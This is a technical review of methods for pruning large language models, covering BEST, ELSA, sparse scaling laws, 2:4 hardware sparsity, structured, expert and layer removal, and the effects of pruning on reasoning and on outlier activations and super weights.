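An experiment on OPT-125M at 90% sparsity helps separate the effect of the training target from that of the amount of text. With few samples, training the pruned model to match the dense one worked better than next-token prediction. Matching the dense model soon stopped bringing improvement, however, while next-token prediction kept getting better up to about 32,000 samples. The advantage of next-token prediction is therefore that it can use more text. It brings little benefit at moderate sparsity. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50%, ELSA's perplexity of 7.50 is worse than the 6.92 of Wanda, which does no training.

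### BEST

Jang and colleagues later went further with a simpler method, BEST, which deletes weights in small batches during continued training. They cite an earlier model, Sparse Llama, as evidence that language models can work well beyond moderate sparsity. Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues described that model in *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational LLaMA Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024).

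BEST gives each weight the score

$$\hat s_i=\tfrac12\,\hat v_i\,w_i^2$$

where $\hat v_i$ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. This is the Optimal Brain Damage formula with $\hat v_i$ in place of the second derivative. The score estimates the effect on the whole model's loss, so BEST can rank all the weights in the model together and let each matrix end up with a different sparsity. Ranking by size alone doesn't work this way. On OPT-125M at 90% sparsity, a single ranking across the model raised the perplexity of magnitude pruning from 47.62 to 54.79. Typical weight sizes differ between matrices, and the common threshold nearly wiped out the value and output matrices in attention. With BEST's score, the common ranking lowered perplexity from 44.49 to 43.84.

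The target sparsity follows a cubic curve. If pruning starts at zero and lasts $T$ steps, then after $t$ steps it is

$$S_t=S_{\text{final}}\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^3\right]$$

A run has 4,000 training steps and uses 524 million tokens. The pruning phase takes 2,000 steps and updates the mask every 40 steps. The mask then stays fixed while the surviving weights continue to train. For a final sparsity of 90%, the model reaches 52% a quarter of the way through the pruning phase and 79% halfway through it. Most deletions therefore come early, when many weights are still easy to replace.

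BEST used 524 million tokens for retraining and ELSA used 67 million, so Jang and colleagues also ran BEST with ELSA's data and token budget. To match BEST's original budget, they gave the one-shot methods 524 million tokens of retraining. The table shows LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2, where the dense model scores 5.47.

| Method | Training tokens | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
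| ELSA | 67 million | 13.20 | 26.97 | 38.91 | 55.94 |
| BEST | 67 million | 12.58 | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
| Magnitude, then retraining | 524 million | 7.72 | 13.18 | 20.52 | 50.40 |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 524 million | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| BEST | 524 million | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

With the larger budget, BEST's loss is higher than the dense model's by 0.32 nats per token at 70% sparsity, 0.75 at 90%, 0.90 at 95% and 1.28 at 99% (by subtraction; a nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms). One-shot SparseGPT's loss was 1.6 nats higher than the dense model's at 70% sparsity, a larger increase than BEST's at 99%.

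At 70% sparsity, nearly all of this improvement comes from retraining. Magnitude pruning raises perplexity to about 44,000, but retraining brings the model within 0.03 nats of BEST. Deleting the chosen weights all at once by BEST's score, then retraining, gives a perplexity only 0.01 higher than deleting them gradually. At this sparsity, it hardly matters which weights are deleted, provided that retraining can adjust the rest to compensate. The method matters more at higher sparsity. At 90%, deleting the weights all at once gives a perplexity of 14.11, compared with 11.60 for gradual deletion, and at 99%, retrained SparseGPT is 0.59 nats worse than BEST.

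The larger budget helps a lot, but Jang and colleagues changed the training text as well as the amount. The shorter runs used web text from C4, and the longer ones used SlimPajama, which mixes several kinds of sources. Training only on C4 seems to make a model worse at Wikipedia articles in particular. At 70% sparsity, ELSA's loss rises by 0.88 nats on WikiText-2 and 0.66 on C4, while BEST's rises by 0.32 and 0.28 after training on SlimPajama. The change of text probably explains some of the gap between the two budgets on WikiText-2.

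The results at the highest sparsities are probably not the best possible either. At 99% sparsity, LLaMA-2-13B has a perplexity of 22.07, worse than the 7B model's 19.67, although the 13B model keeps nearly twice as many weights. Jang and colleagues trained the 13B model at a fifth of the 7B model's learning rate, which may explain the difference.

With suitable software, the zeros also save time and memory. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, generating one text at a time, LLaMA-2-7B at 95% sparsity produced 176 tokens per second and needed 2.19 GB of memory, compared with 54 tokens per second and 13.6 GB for the dense model. Removing 95% of the weights reduced memory only by a factor of 6.2, partly because the computer also has to store the position of each remaining weight. With the same card and software, Lee and colleagues measured 217 tokens per second and 1.74 GB for ELSA at 95% sparsity.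 At 70% sparsity their gains were much smaller, with 1.9 times the dense model's speed and memory reduced by a factor of 2.4.

### Problem-solving after retraining

Retraining recovers some abilities much better than others. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base after pruning it with BEST. The table covers seven multiple-choice tasks, GSM8K's maths problems, and NQ-Open's factual questions, which need a short written answer.

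| Measure | Dense | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 6.93 | 9.00 | 13.49 | 16.08 | 23.39 |
| Seven fixed-answer tasks (%) | 65.09 | 57.83 | 44.79 | 41.58 | 38.99 |
| NQ-Open (%) | 25.9 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (%) | 87.64 | 28.05 | 2.35 | 2.88 | 2.12 |

At 70% sparsity the loss is only 0.26 nats higher, but the GSM8K score has fallen by two thirds. At 90% the model solves almost none of the problems. In one of Jang and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the pay of a woman who works 45 hours at $10 an hour, with 1.2 times that rate after the first 40 hours. The dense model gives the correct answer, $460. At 70% sparsity the model calculates the overtime rate of $12 but doesn't multiply it by the five extra hours, and answers $412. At 95% it repeats parts of the question.

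Guessing would score about 36% on the fixed-answer tasks. At 90% sparsity, the model scores 61.71% on BoolQ and 53.43% on RTE, where each question has only two possible answers. Several of the ruined one-shot models score exactly 62.17% and 52.71% on these tasks, presumably by giving the same answer every time. However, the pruned model has kept some knowledge, since it answers 56.48% of the easier ARC science questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing, though the dense model gets 81.69%.

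The drop in GSM8K scores could come from having too few weights for multi-step reasoning or from the retraining text. Jang and colleagues did not select any of that text to preserve maths skills, and they suggest that targeted data or further training might restore what was lost. Training the dense Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 524 million tokens would show how much of the drop comes from the text. Without that comparison, the scores show the effect of this recipe, but not how much reasoning a model with 30% of its weights could do.

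### The same number of weights in a dense model

Jang and colleagues conclude that the usual sparsity limit for language models comes from the restricted methods researchers have used and is not intrinsic. The perplexity results support this for the collapse near 70% sparsity, which disappears with retraining. They don't show that the deleted weights were useless, since a model might still work after losing 90% of its weights simply because a model a tenth of the size also works. A stricter test is whether the pruned model beats a dense model with as many weights as the pruned model has left.

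The table makes this comparison for four pairs of models, using WikiText-2 perplexity. The first two pairs come from Jang and colleagues. The other two use results that Lee and colleagues report separately for pruned and dense models.

| Pruned model | Perplexity | Dense model of similar size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B at 90.5%, BEST | 25.23 | OPT-125M | 27.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B at 67%, BEST | 12.03 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.87 |
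| OPT-1.3B at 90%, ELSA | 61.52 | OPT-125M | 27.65 |
| LLaMA-2-13B at 50%, ELSA | 6.54 | LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 |

BEST beats a smaller dense model in both comparisons, by 0.09 and 0.07 nats, a margin Jang and colleagues call narrow. ELSA loses to a smaller dense model by 0.80 nats on OPT, even though it outperformed every other pruning method in those tests. It also loses on LLaMA-2 at 50% sparsity. The best method Lee and colleagues tried on LLaMA-2-13B at that sparsity, a layerwise method called SAFE, reached a perplexity of 5.73, which is still worse than that of the dense 7B model.

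Starting from a much larger model doesn't guarantee that BEST will beat a smaller dense model. Qwen2.5-32B at 95% sparsity keeps about 1.6 billion weights and has a perplexity of 12.98. The dense Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 12.87 with about a third as many weights. A longer retraining run than Jang and colleagues used might reverse this result.

Counting only non-zero weights also favours the pruned model, because the count leaves out the mask that records their positions. When 9.5% of positions hold a weight, the mask takes at least 0.45 bits per position, or about 4.8 bits per surviving weight. With 16-bit weights, that adds about 30% to the storage of the pruned OPT-1.3B. For the pruned Qwen model, the minimum is about 17%. A dense model with that much extra storage might close gaps as small as 0.09 and 0.07 nats.

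### What the pruned model inherits

The pruned model also benefits from its parent's training. If OPT-1.3B and OPT-125M were trained on the same amount of text, the larger model's training took about ten times as much computation. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* that a fair comparison gives the dense model the same training computation as the pruned one. If a parent is trained for 100,000 steps and then loses half its weights, they would compare it with a dense model of half the size trained for 200,000 steps, plus enough extra steps to match the computation used in pruning. By this standard, the dense OPT-125M should get about ten times as much training, and it might then outperform the pruned model. Someone who already has the larger model doesn't need to train it again, so pruning it may take less computation than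 any other way of getting a small model.

Frantar and colleagues measured the value of this inheritance in image models. They trained three vision transformers on 16 billion images each, then pruned them gradually while training on a further 5.6% of that amount. They estimated how much data a model pruned during training from scratch would need to reach the same loss. At 50% sparsity it would need 4.4 to 4.9 times as much data as the short pruning run, and at 87.5% only 2.5 to 2.7 times as much. The parent's training thus saves less data at high sparsity, and they suggest this is because a very sparse model ends up further from where it started.

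In BEST, Jang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with a learning rate ten times as high at 95% sparsity as at 70%, so the surviving weights could move much further from their original values. A retrained sparse model is therefore weak evidence that the dense model already contained it, since it may have learned some of what it computes after pruning. Frankle and Carbin separated what was inherited from what was learned in small image classifiers by keeping the pruning mask and giving the remaining weights new random values. The same test on a pruned language model would show how much the original values help.

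### Scaling laws for sparse training

Pruning during the original training makes the comparison with a dense model cleaner, because there is no fully trained parent model. The two studies below aim for the lowest loss at a given size, unlike work that trains sparse models for interpretability.

Frantar and colleagues trained 48 versions of T5, a transformer that learns by filling gaps in text, with up to 85 million non-zero weights and about 65 billion tokens. They deleted the smallest weights gradually between 25% and 75% of the way through training. The final loss closely followed this formula, where $S$ is sparsity, $N$ is the number of non-zero weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens:

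$$L(S,N,D)=\left(a_S(1-S)^{b_S}+c_S\right)N^{-b_N}+\left(\frac{a_D}{D}\right)^{b_D}+c$$

The formula also came close to the measured loss of a much larger T5, which started with 2.3 billion weights and lost 75% of them. Sparsity affects only the first term, which describes the model's capacity. To find the dense model that matches a sparse one on the same data, set the two capacity terms equal. The dense model then needs more weights than the sparse one by a factor of

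$$\frac{N_{\text{dense}}}{N}=\left(\frac{a_S+c_S}{a_S(1-S)^{b_S}+c_S}\right)^{1/b_N}$$

For T5 the fitted values are $a_S=16.8$, $b_S=0.722$, $c_S=45.0$ and $b_N=0.245$. At 75% sparsity, $(0.25)^{0.722}$ is 0.368, so the fraction is $61.8/51.2=1.21$, and raising it to the power $1/0.245$ gives 2.16. A sparse model with 100 million non-zero weights should therefore match a dense model with 216 million. But the sparse model began training with 400 million weights, so pruning still removed nearly half of its original capacity.

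| Final sparsity | Weights left from 400 million | Dense model with equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 million | 318 million |
| 75% | 100 million | 216 million |
| 87.5% | 50 million | 132 million |

Each surviving weight is worth more as sparsity rises, but the formula levels off at a factor of about 3.7 as $S$ approaches 1. This limit is an extrapolation and probably optimistic, since Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results at very high sparsity. They also cite pruning experiments on Gopher, a text-generating model, where the largest advantage was 2.5 times at 90% sparsity. The T5 formula gives 2.8 at that sparsity. At about the same sparsity, BEST only just beats a dense model of equal size. The models and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that brief retraining after pruning gains less than pruning throughout training.

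A sparse model can also be a poor use of computation, because training begins with many more weights than the model will keep. Frantar and colleagues found that, for a fixed final size and training compute, 50% sparsity becomes the best choice for T5 only after long training. If the hardware can skip every zero as soon as it appears, this happens within three times the training length at which a dense model makes the best use of its computation. If the hardware can't skip any zeros during training, it takes about 70 times that length.

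Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found a simpler rule. They took the Chinchilla law, a standard formula for the loss of dense models, and replaced the number of weights with its average over training, $\bar N$:

$$L=\frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

They fitted this to 30 models of the LLaMA 2 design that started with 58 to 468 million weights. The predictions were off by 0.016 on average, and by 0.03 at 60% sparsity, where the fit was worst. The most reliable schedule they tried spent the first quarter of the computation on dense training, the next half on gradual pruning and the last quarter on training the final sparse model.

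Each step takes less computation as weights are removed, so these shares of computation correspond to different shares of the training steps. In a run that ends at 80% sparsity, about 10% of the steps use the full model, 40% use about half of it on average, and 50% use a fifth. The average is $0.1\times1+0.4\times0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.4$. A model that starts with a billion weights and ends with 200 million should therefore match a dense model of 400 million, twice its final size, trained on the same text. The T5 formula gives a factor of 2.3 at 80% sparsity, so the two laws roughly agree. In theory, both models would need the same computation, but Jin and colleagues only masked the deleted weights and still did the arithmetic for them, which can make a run at 80% sparsity take up to five times as much computation.

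Jin and colleagues' law suggests why it can help to train weights that the final model doesn't need, which is the question behind the lottery ticket hypothesis. If loss depends on the model's average size during training, the deleted weights helped the others reach good values before they were removed. The final network can therefore be small even if a network of that size would not have been easy to train from the start.

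The law can't hold for every schedule. LLaMA-2-7B was dense for its whole original training, so pruning it afterwards barely changes the average. The formula would predict almost no damage at 95% sparsity, but BEST's loss is 0.90 nats higher than the dense model's. Jin and colleagues saw early signs of this failure in their own runs. When they spent half the computation on dense training instead of a quarter, the final loss was higher, especially at high sparsity, because the sparse model had less time to recover.

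## Removing weights in patterns that hardware can use

A pruned model runs faster only if the hardware can skip its zeros, and zeros scattered through a matrix are hard to skip. GPUs and their software multiply large dense matrices very efficiently. If half the weights are missing at irregular positions, nearly every part of the matrix still contains weights to multiply, and the GPU must also look up where they are. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) notes that even with specialised software, the speedup is smaller than the sparsity would suggest. When Jang and colleagues removed 95% of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B, for example, the model generated text only 3.3 times as fast.

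The 2:4 pattern and structured pruning avoid this problem. But they rule out most of the masks that an unrestricted method could choose, so they usually damage the model more at the same sparsity.

### How a GPU uses 2:4 sparsity

In 2:4 sparsity, the GPU stores the two remaining values from every group of four weights, with a 2-bit position for each. The group (0, 0.7, 0, −0.3) becomes the values 0.7 and −0.3 with the positions "second" and "fourth". The GPU uses the positions to pick the two matching inputs, so it does two multiplications instead of four. This limits the speed-up to a factor of two. With 16-bit weights, a group shrinks from 64 bits to 36, or 56% of its original size.

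Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, timed the pattern on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. With weights and activations in 8 bits, 2:4 sparsity made the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. A complete 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 processed prompts only 27% faster and generated text only 16–18% faster, because attention and other steps did not speed up. With 16-bit weights, sparsity did not speed up prompt processing, whereas storing the dense model in 8 bits made it 42% faster. Qin therefore recommends 2:4 sparsity only once the weights are at the lowest precision the GPU supports. Two widely used open-source packages, vLLM and LLM Compressor, dropped support for 2:4 sparsity in 2026 because few people used it.

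### What the pattern costs

The 2:4 pattern removes two weights from every group of four, even if all four are important, and allows two to remain even if none are. Qin calculates that if the weights follow a normal distribution, the two smallest in each group hold 13.2% of the total squared weight. Removing the smallest half of all the weights, regardless of position, would remove only 7.1% (arithmetic).

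The difference is large in real models too. The table gives LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 at 50% sparsity, compared with 5.12 for the dense model. The free-placement results come from Yu and colleagues, and the 2:4 results come from *MaskLLM* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2024).

| One-shot method | Free placement | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 14.90 | 54.71 |
| Wanda | 6.41 | 11.29 |

With Wanda, loss rises by 0.22 nats per token under free placement and by 0.79 under 2:4. The looser 4:8 pattern keeps four weights in every eight, which allows 70 masks for eight weights, compared with 36 for two 2:4 groups. In *MaskPro* (2025), Wanda with 4:8 sparsity raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 8.71 to 15.28, a loss increase of 0.56 nats per token. The dense model's perplexity differs from that in the other two tests, so the set-up was not the same, but the 4:8 increase falls between the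 free-placement and 2:4 increases, as expected.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have a stricter rule than 2:4 for 4-bit weights. The pattern divides each group of eight weights into four adjacent pairs and keeps two pairs, so each group has only six possible masks. When Qin pruned Llama-3.1-8B to this pattern in one shot, its perplexity reached 108.83, compared with 21.74 for a simulated 2:4 mask at the same precision.

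### Learning the mask

A better choice of weights removes much of the cost of 2:4 sparsity. There are six ways to keep two weights out of four, and Fang and colleagues gave each group a probability for each of the six masks. They then trained these probabilities on the language-modelling loss and left the model's weights unchanged. Gradient descent can't work directly on a choice between six options, so they used a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax:

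$$\tilde y_i=\frac{\exp\left((\ln p_i+g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}\exp\left((\ln p_j+g_j)/\tau\right)},\qquad \tilde M=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\tilde y_i M_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of mask $M_i$, and $g_i$ is random noise that varies the masks tried during training. At a high temperature $\tau$ the result $\tilde M$ is a blend of several masks, and as $\tau$ falls it approaches a single one. After 2,000 training steps, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.72, compared with 10.42 for SparseGPT, which does adjust the weights. The model has about 1.6 billion groups, and the usual scores evidently lead to poor choices in many of them.

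*SparseForge* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains the weights and the mask together. Each mask entry can take any value between zero and one, and training gradually pushes the two highest-scoring entries in each group towards one and the others towards zero. The score is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency, computed with an estimate of the curvature. Scoring by weight size instead lowered LLaMA-2-7B's mean accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks from 57.23% to 55.61%.

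After 5 billion tokens of training, LLaMA-2-7B at 2:4 sparsity averaged 57.27% on a slightly different set of tasks, above the dense model's 56.43%, but its perplexity was still higher, at 6.09 against 5.12. The training text probably explains the higher accuracy. In a shorter run, replacing web text from C4 with a mixture called Dolmino raised mean accuracy by 2 points, and the dense model had no extra training on Dolmino. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.2 points on eight other models, which Liu and colleagues trained only on C4.

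Liu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the mask matters more than the amount of retraining. Their comparison supports this for accuracy but not for perplexity. Plain retraining on 10 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 5.78, while an earlier method, CAST, reached 5.21 on 40 billion.

### Distillation and the return of reasoning

Many of these methods retrain the pruned model by distillation, which trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training instead rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. The teacher is usually the original dense model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, leaving out distillation reduced mean accuracy by 1.5 points, and using a larger 13-billion-parameter teacher reduced it by 2.4 points.

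Qin pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 2:4 sparsity with SparseGPT, then kept the mask fixed while distilling the dense model into the pruned one with 1 billion tokens. The table compares the resulting model with Sparse-Llama, a 2:4 model that other researchers made from Llama-3.1-8B with 13 billion tokens. This Sparse-Llama is different from the Sparse Llama that Agarwalla and colleagues made. All four versions in the table use 8-bit weights and activations, and the GSM8K scores are for 250 problems.

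| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| 2:4, one-shot | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| 2:4, 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| 2:4, 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |

The two retrained models have almost the same perplexity, but one solves twice as many problems. Sparse-Llama shows that a model can lose half the weights in its linear layers and still do school maths as well as before. Its lead over the dense model could be chance, since the test had only 250 problems. The cause of the recovery is less clear, because the two retrained models differ in both the kind and amount of text they were trained on. In Qin's run, the GSM8K score jumped within the first 250 million tokens and then barely moved while perplexity kept falling, so more of the same text might not have helped much.

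### Removing neurons and attention heads

Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues propose a method called Putri, which removes neurons from the MLPs one layer at a time:

1. Run calibration text through the model and measure the squared size of each neuron's output.
2. Delete the neurons with the smallest outputs.
3. Refit the down matrix so that the remaining neurons reproduce the layer's original output as closely as possible.
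4. Move to the next layer, using the outputs of the layers already pruned.

If $X$ holds the outputs of all the neurons on the calibration text, $X_P$ those of the neurons that remain and $W$ the original down matrix, written with one row per neuron, the refitted matrix is the least-squares solution

$$\hat W_P=(X_P^{T}X_P)^{-1}X_P^{T}XW$$

SparseGPT makes the same kind of repair after deleting single weights.

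Attention heads are harder to remove from newer models. Older head-pruning methods assumed that every head had its own query, key and value. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 and Qwen 3 use, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Putri therefore removes a key-value head together with all its query heads. It measures perplexity with each group deleted in turn, then removes the groups whose deletion raises perplexity least. In Llama 3 8B, a group has four query heads and about 5.2 million weights by calculation, five times as many as a single query head with its share of the output matrix.

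The next table shows WikiText-2 perplexity at 50% sparsity, without retraining.

| Method | Units removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.41 | 7.59 |
| ShortGPT | Whole layers | 14,208 | infinite |
| BlockPruner | Attention blocks and MLPs | 163 | 39.25 |
| 2SSP | Neurons and attention blocks | 34.75 | 19.39 |
| Putri | Neurons and heads | 39.25 | 15.16 |

Removing smaller units generally does less damage, although 2SSP removes whole attention blocks and still beats Putri on Llama. Even the better methods lose a lot at 50% sparsity. Putri raises the loss of Qwen3-8B by 1.07 nats, about as much as SparseGPT does at 70% on the base version of that model. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues say their results make 95% sparsity possible with structured pruning, but Llama-3.1-8B then has a perplexity of 1,696, which is too high for it to write usable text.

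How a method chooses which units to remove can matter more than the size of the units. In *GroupMask* (2026), four structured methods gave LLaMA-2-7B perplexities from 9.84 to 109.43 at 50% sparsity. The best of them, DISP-LLM, beat Wanda and SparseGPT with 2:4 sparsity (11.02 and 10.17), even though it did not adjust the remaining weights.

### Removing experts

Some recent models have an extra kind of unit to remove. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed experts, neurons or whole layers without retraining, then let the models try each maths or coding problem hundreds or thousands of times. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds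 is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The model's coverage is the average over all problems. The table shows how much of the original model's coverage remained, averaged over four sets of problems, with 2,048 attempts per maths problem and 512 per coding problem.

| Half of these removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| MLP width | 48.4% | 18.8% |
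| Layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

The methods in the first two rows produce models of almost equal size, about 18.5 billion parameters for Qwen. Removing experts saves memory but hardly any computation, because each token still passes through as many experts as before. Reducing the width of the MLPs saves both, which helps explain why it does more harm.

A pruned model can also become less reliable while keeping its coverage. With half its experts removed, GLM kept all its coverage but only 75.8% of its accuracy on a single attempt. With 80% of its experts removed, Qwen needed 1,319 attempts per problem to reach 90% of its original coverage on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 20 before pruning, and it generated 60 times as many tokens. Some of those successes may be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 2,048 random guesses would include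 the right one 87% of the time. But Qwen with 60% of its layers removed solved no AIME problem in 512 attempts, so not every broken model benefits from luck.

### Removing whole layers

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so deleting a layer leaves a model that still runs. ShortGPT chooses which layers to delete by a score called Block Influence, which Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026) give in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*. If $x_i$ is the residual stream for a token before layer $i$ and $x_{i+1}$ the stream after it, the score is

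$$\mathrm{BI}_i=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i\cdot x_{i+1}}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_{i+1}\|}\right]$$

The average is over the tokens of a calibration text. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream scores close to zero. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores.

By this measure, a large part of a model looks removable. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ShortGPT kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after deleting 20–30% of its layers, and that later work raised this to over 90% with fine-tuning.

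A low score may say more about the size of the residual stream than about the layer. Most current language models normalise the stream before each block reads it:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+f_i(\mathrm{norm}(x_i))$$

The block's input always has about the same size, so its output doesn't automatically grow with the stream. The stream itself does grow, because each layer adds to it. For a small change $\Delta$, He and colleagues show that the score is approximately

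$$\mathrm{BI}\approx\frac{\|\Delta_\perp\|^2}{2\|x\|^2}$$

where $\Delta_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to the stream. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After $n$ layers the stream has length $\sqrt n$, and the next layer's score is about $1/(2n)$. It is 0.106 after four layers and 0.015 after 32, although every layer adds the same amount.

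In trained models the effect can be stronger. Research on the "curse of depth", summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth in models that normalise this way. The deeper layers then barely change the stream relative to its size.

Growth can't be the whole explanation, because growth alone would give the last layers the lowest scores. In Monjur and colleagues' tests, the first two layers that ShortGPT removed were 16 and 17 in one model and 20 and 17 in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. He and colleagues also found that the last layer of Qwen-2.5-7B changes the stream much more than the middle layers do. A layer that changes the stream's direction only slightly could still add information that later layers depend on, and the cosine would not show this.

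Deleting individual weights can also make whole layers removable as a side effect. Liao, Quétu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ReLU networks in *Layer Collapse Can Be Induced by Unstructured Pruning*. A ReLU neuron whose input is always positive, or always negative, acts as a linear function. If pruning does this to every neuron in a layer, the layer becomes linear and can be merged into its neighbours. Most current language models use the Swish function, which is curved, so the argument doesn't carry over to them directly.

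### Long reasoning after layer removal

Multiple-choice tests miss much of the damage from removing layers. When He and colleagues removed eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model lost only 3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but could no longer solve any GSM8K math problems.

Pruning harms long reasoning even more. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write out long chains of reasoning, with between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Without pruning, longer reasoning gave better answers. After losing two or three layers, Qwen3-8B scored far lower and gained little from longer reasoning. Losing just one layer badly damaged s1.1-7B. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of removing one layer from Qwen3-8B. Its introduction describes a collapse on AIME problems, but in its main experiments the model kept most of the benefit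 of longer reasoning.

The pruned models often got stuck in loops. On one AIME problem, s1.1-7B correctly found the prime number 17, then repeated the same statement about divisibility until it ran out of tokens. Changing the sampling settings did not fix this. Fine-tuning the pruned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 worked solutions helped, but it still fell further behind the original model as the thinking budget grew. This is much less training than the billions of tokens used for 2:4 models, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether retraining on that scale would work.

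Monjur and colleagues ran similar tests on the same two models but used Wanda to remove individual weights. With 10% or 20% of the weights removed, Qwen3-8B did about as well as the full model on maths and science problems, and sometimes up to 10 points better. Removing one or two whole layers, only 3–7% of the parameters, did serious harm. Removing 3–7% of the weights individually gave results similar to those at 10% and 20%, so the number of weights removed can't explain the difference. Removing a layer takes out important weights along with dispensable ones, while Wanda can leave the important ones in place.

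The claim that pruning improves reasoning is weaker. One of the test sets has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the reported spreads in Qwen3-8B's scores on it were 3 to 8 points over three runs. Removing individual weights isn't always safe either. At 20% sparsity and the longest thinking budget, s1.1-7B solved 81.1% of MATH500 problems after pruning with Wanda but only 63.6% after magnitude pruning. Sheth and colleagues found that Wanda at the same sparsity reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on science questions. Monjur and colleagues did not test the removal of individual weights above 20% sparsity, and at that level the scattered zeros would hardly speed up a GPU.

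### Pruned models against smaller originals

Restricting the pattern makes it harder for a pruned model to beat a smaller dense one. With Fang and colleagues' learned 2:4 masks, LLaMA-2-13B has a perplexity of 5.85 and a mean accuracy of 56.74%. The dense LLaMA-2-7B does better on both, at 5.12 and 57.16%, and takes slightly less memory because the pruned model must also store the positions of its remaining weights. In a smaller pair, however, a 2-billion-parameter model with learned 2:4 masks did better than a dense model of 843 million parameters, with a perplexity of 11.42 compared with 12.42, though it kept more weights than the dense model has.

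Song and Zheng narrowed the MLPs of Qwen3.5-9B by a quarter, to the same width as those of Qwen3.5-4B. The pruned model did worse than the original 4B model on all four sets of problems, both on a single attempt and with repeated attempts. They also removed three quarters of the experts from a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then performed closer to the original 35-billion-parameter one. With repeated attempts, the two solved the same number of AIME problems. The pruned model did slightly better on another maths set and worse on both coding sets. Song and Zheng did not retrain their pruned models, and distillation might have changed the results, as it did for GSM8K in the 2:4 models.

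## The few large activations and weights that a model cannot lose

The pruning method Wanda can delete half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, more than 3 billion of them, and leave a usable model. In the older Llama-7B, deleting one particular weight makes the model write gibberish. Researchers have found four kinds of component that are tiny compared with the model but whose removal severely damages it.

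An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that is large for most tokens. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured these in *LLM.int8()* while trying to store models in 8 bits. A massive activation is a single value, at one token and one coordinate, that can be 10,000 times the typical size. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described these in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. An attention sink is a token that draws much of the attention in most heads, regardless of the token's meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) identified these in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A super weight is a single entry in a weight matrix. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named it in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*.

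| What is removed | Model | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 outlier dimensions | Models of up to 13 billion parameters | 7 to 11 times as high |
| The massive activations | LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 to 5,729 |
| The first four tokens of a long text (sinks) | LLaMA-2-13B | 5.40 to 5,158 |
| One super weight | Llama-7B | About 1,000 times as high |

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

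Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Zeroing the outlier coordinates cut the average top attention weight from about 40% to 20%. Perplexity rose by only 0.1% when they zeroed seven random coordinates instead.

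The outliers seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers they affected rose from 65% to 100%. The rise was smooth when plotted against perplexity, so Dettmers and colleagues concluded that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text and not only on its size.

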